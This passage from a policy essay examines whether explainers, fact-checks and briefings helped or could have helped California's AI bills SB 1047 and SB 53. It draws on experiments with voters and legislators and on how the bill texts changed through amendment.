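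A recent experiment gives limited support to this idea. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, taught some of their 749 American participants to recognise common misinformation tactics, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority, and reminded them that a claim isn't false just because someone uses such a tactic. Participants then rated the believability of 20 true and false claims on a seven-point scale.

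On average, the lesson widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points compared with no lesson, which could easily have been chance. The gap widened by 0.42 points for claims on unfamiliar topics and 0.04 for familiar ones. Belief in true claims did not fall, so the lesson had not made people suspicious of everything.

If the same pattern held for SB 1047, the best time to explain it was February or March, before most founders had heard of it. Mowshowitz and Ball were already writing then, but Wiener's first long letter did not come until May. The comparison is indirect because Guo and colleagues taught people about tactics, not a particular bill.

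### Fact-checks and what politicians say

Politicians have reasons to avoid false claims even if a fact-check doesn't persuade them. Nyhan and Reifler (2014), in *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, tested this on 1,169 legislators in nine American states during the 2012 election campaign. They divided the legislators at random into three groups:

- one group received three letters warning that fact-checkers could damage their reputations and their chances of re-election;
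- another received letters saying only that researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements;
- the remaining legislators received nothing.

PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, had a partner in every state, so the threat was credible. Between late August and election day, PolitiFact or the press questioned the accuracy of 1.3 percent of the legislators in the warned group and 2.8 percent of the others. The warned legislators did not seem to speak less.

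In whole numbers, that was five warned legislators and 22 others. About a third of the sample received the warnings, so at the others' rate, about eleven warned legislators would have been counted. The finding therefore depends on roughly six people. The difference in PolitiFact ratings alone was not statistically significant. Nyhan and Reifler measured public criticism of legislators' statements, not what the legislators believed or how they voted.

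*Fact-Checking Politicians* (Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio, 2026) describes an Italian experiment that used real fact-checks instead of warnings. The researchers worked with the fact-checking organisation Pagella Politica and followed 55 members of parliament for sixteen weeks in 2021. In each of ten weeks, they randomly chose one member who had said something incorrect the week before, and Pagella Politica published a fact-check and tagged that member on Twitter.

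The ten politicians made fewer incorrect statements for up to eight weeks afterwards, but they didn't make more correct ones. They either said less or made more claims that nobody could verify.

Some opponents of SB 1047 made a similar shift. In April the business coalition raised a catch-22 that anyone could check against the text. By late August its main message was that the bill was "fundamentally flawed". The House Democrats moved from arguing about kill switches to arguing about the proper role of the federal government. The bill had also changed, so corrections may have had little to do with these shifts, and the argument about federal power is legitimate. But the Italian result is a good reason not to assume that people who drop a false claim now accept the accurate one.

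The threat of public embarrassment by an outsider is probably the part of these experiments that applies to SB 1047. But most corrections of the bill's critics came from people campaigning for it, whom the critics could dismiss. Brookings was harder to dismiss, but its article appeared only two days before the veto.

### Can a briefing change a vote?

A briefing can only influence officials who open it. Kalla and Porter (2020) invited 2,346 American legislators to view a website showing their constituents' policy opinions. According to PoliSciData's *Beyond the Dashboard*, only 11 percent looked in one experiment and 2.3 percent in the other, and those who did were no better at judging public opinion. Emailing legislators a 15,000-word guide to an AI bill probably wouldn't have worked much better.

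In-person briefings have done more. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information* (Zelizer 2018) reports an experiment in which a staff member of a state legislature's Veterans Caucus briefed legislators one at a time on randomly chosen bills. The briefings raised the cosponsorship rate by 60 percent. One bill had a drafting flaw, and legislators who learned of it in a briefing were less likely to cosponsor the bill or vote for it.

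The briefings provide the most direct evidence that explaining a bill's text can change votes. They convinced legislators who were already inclined to support a proposal but not those who were unlikely to, which widened the divide between the two groups. That would be a drawback for a contested bill. The briefings had the largest effect when the legislator and the source of the information were similar.

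SB 1047 was far more controversial than most bills about veterans, so an effect of the same size is unlikely. The method is easier to transfer, since it only involves someone who works at the legislature explaining one bill to one legislator who is still deciding. For SB 1047, the committee reports and Painter's testimony about the cost of testing came closest to this. Both were brief compared with the independent guides, or at least arrived when members needed them. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, by Scott, Collier and colleagues, lists timeliness, relevance and brevity among the qualities that make policymakers most likely to use research.

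The survey by Spohn and colleagues suggests that politics would have mattered too. Officials were 8.9 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme under favourable political conditions, such as a supportive city council, than under unfavourable ones. A randomised experiment instead of focus groups added only 2.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The size of a programme's benefit mattered most, and a large effect added 28 points compared with no effect.

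If California's legislators think even somewhat like the survey's respondents, Anthropic's cautious approval in August may have helped the bill more than a better FAQ would have. This is a guess, because only 2.5 percent of respondents held elected office and less than 1 percent of those invited took part.

### SB 53 and its annotated text

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which became law on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). *Introducing SB53.info* announced a website that printed the bill with notes on its political and scientific background. The site was deliberately neutral, and the announcement argued separately that the bill would probably do good, whereas Mowshowitz had put the text, the explanation and the argument in one document.

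The same author's FAQ addressed several fears left over from SB 1047. It explained that SB 53 created no new agency, did not require a kill switch and did not make companies liable for harm caused by their models. It also named OpenAI and xAI as the only developers then known to meet both of the bill's thresholds, which probably reassured startups more than a figure in FLOP would have.

Both the announcement and the FAQ cited the bill by section number, which let readers check their claims. One person replied to the announcement by citing a section that the summary had left out, on the risks of AI models that companies use internally.

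Neither document could reflect later amendments, though. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a report for a hearing on 11 September, lists changes that made parts of the announcement outdated.

| The announcement's description | The bill by September |
|---|---|
| An independent auditor must certify that the developer follows its safety policy | No audit requirement |
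| The Attorney General runs the system for reporting incidents | The Office of Emergency Services runs it |
| Whistleblower protection extends to contractors | Contractors removed |
| Fines can reach millions of dollars | The maximum is $1 million |

Fixed numbers in a bill can also change when it is amended. The FAQ's revenue threshold went from $100 million to $500 million for the bill's main duties.

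It would be wrong to credit these explainers with SB 53's success. The Senate had already passed it by 37 votes to 0 before the site appeared, and the two bills differed in other ways that could explain the result:

- SB 53 was much narrower. It mainly required large developers to publish and follow their own safety plans, and it did not ban the release of dangerous models or require a shutdown capability.
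- Its good-faith exemption for false statements dealt with much of the old argument about perjury.
- It drew on the recommendations of a working group that Newsom himself had set up.
- Anthropic supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups opposed it "unless amended", whereas in 2024 the Chamber's coalition had said that no clarification could repair SB 1047.

The narrower bill, SB 53, also needed less explanation. It kept the definition of AI that Howard had criticised in SB 1047, almost certainly because Californian drafters now used it as standard. But it also defined a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. That describes base models well, so it would be much harder to argue that SB 53 covered hardly any of them. Those few extra words mostly settled Howard's dispute with the Assembly's staff, which had required a history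 of several definitions.

Explainers published after SB 53 became law were easier to write. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* could describe the finished act and quote Newsom's reasons for signing it. AGORA's database entry, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes the month of the version in its title, gives the dates the bill was proposed and enacted, and links to the official text. It also carries a notice that a second editor has not yet checked the summary. The campaign's FAQ on SB 1047 would have misled fewer people if its heading had also given the month of the version it described.

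It is unclear whether the people explaining AI bills in 2026 routinely date and annotate the text. Unlike a finished law, which needs a date only once, a pending bill requires someone to recheck every note after each amendment.
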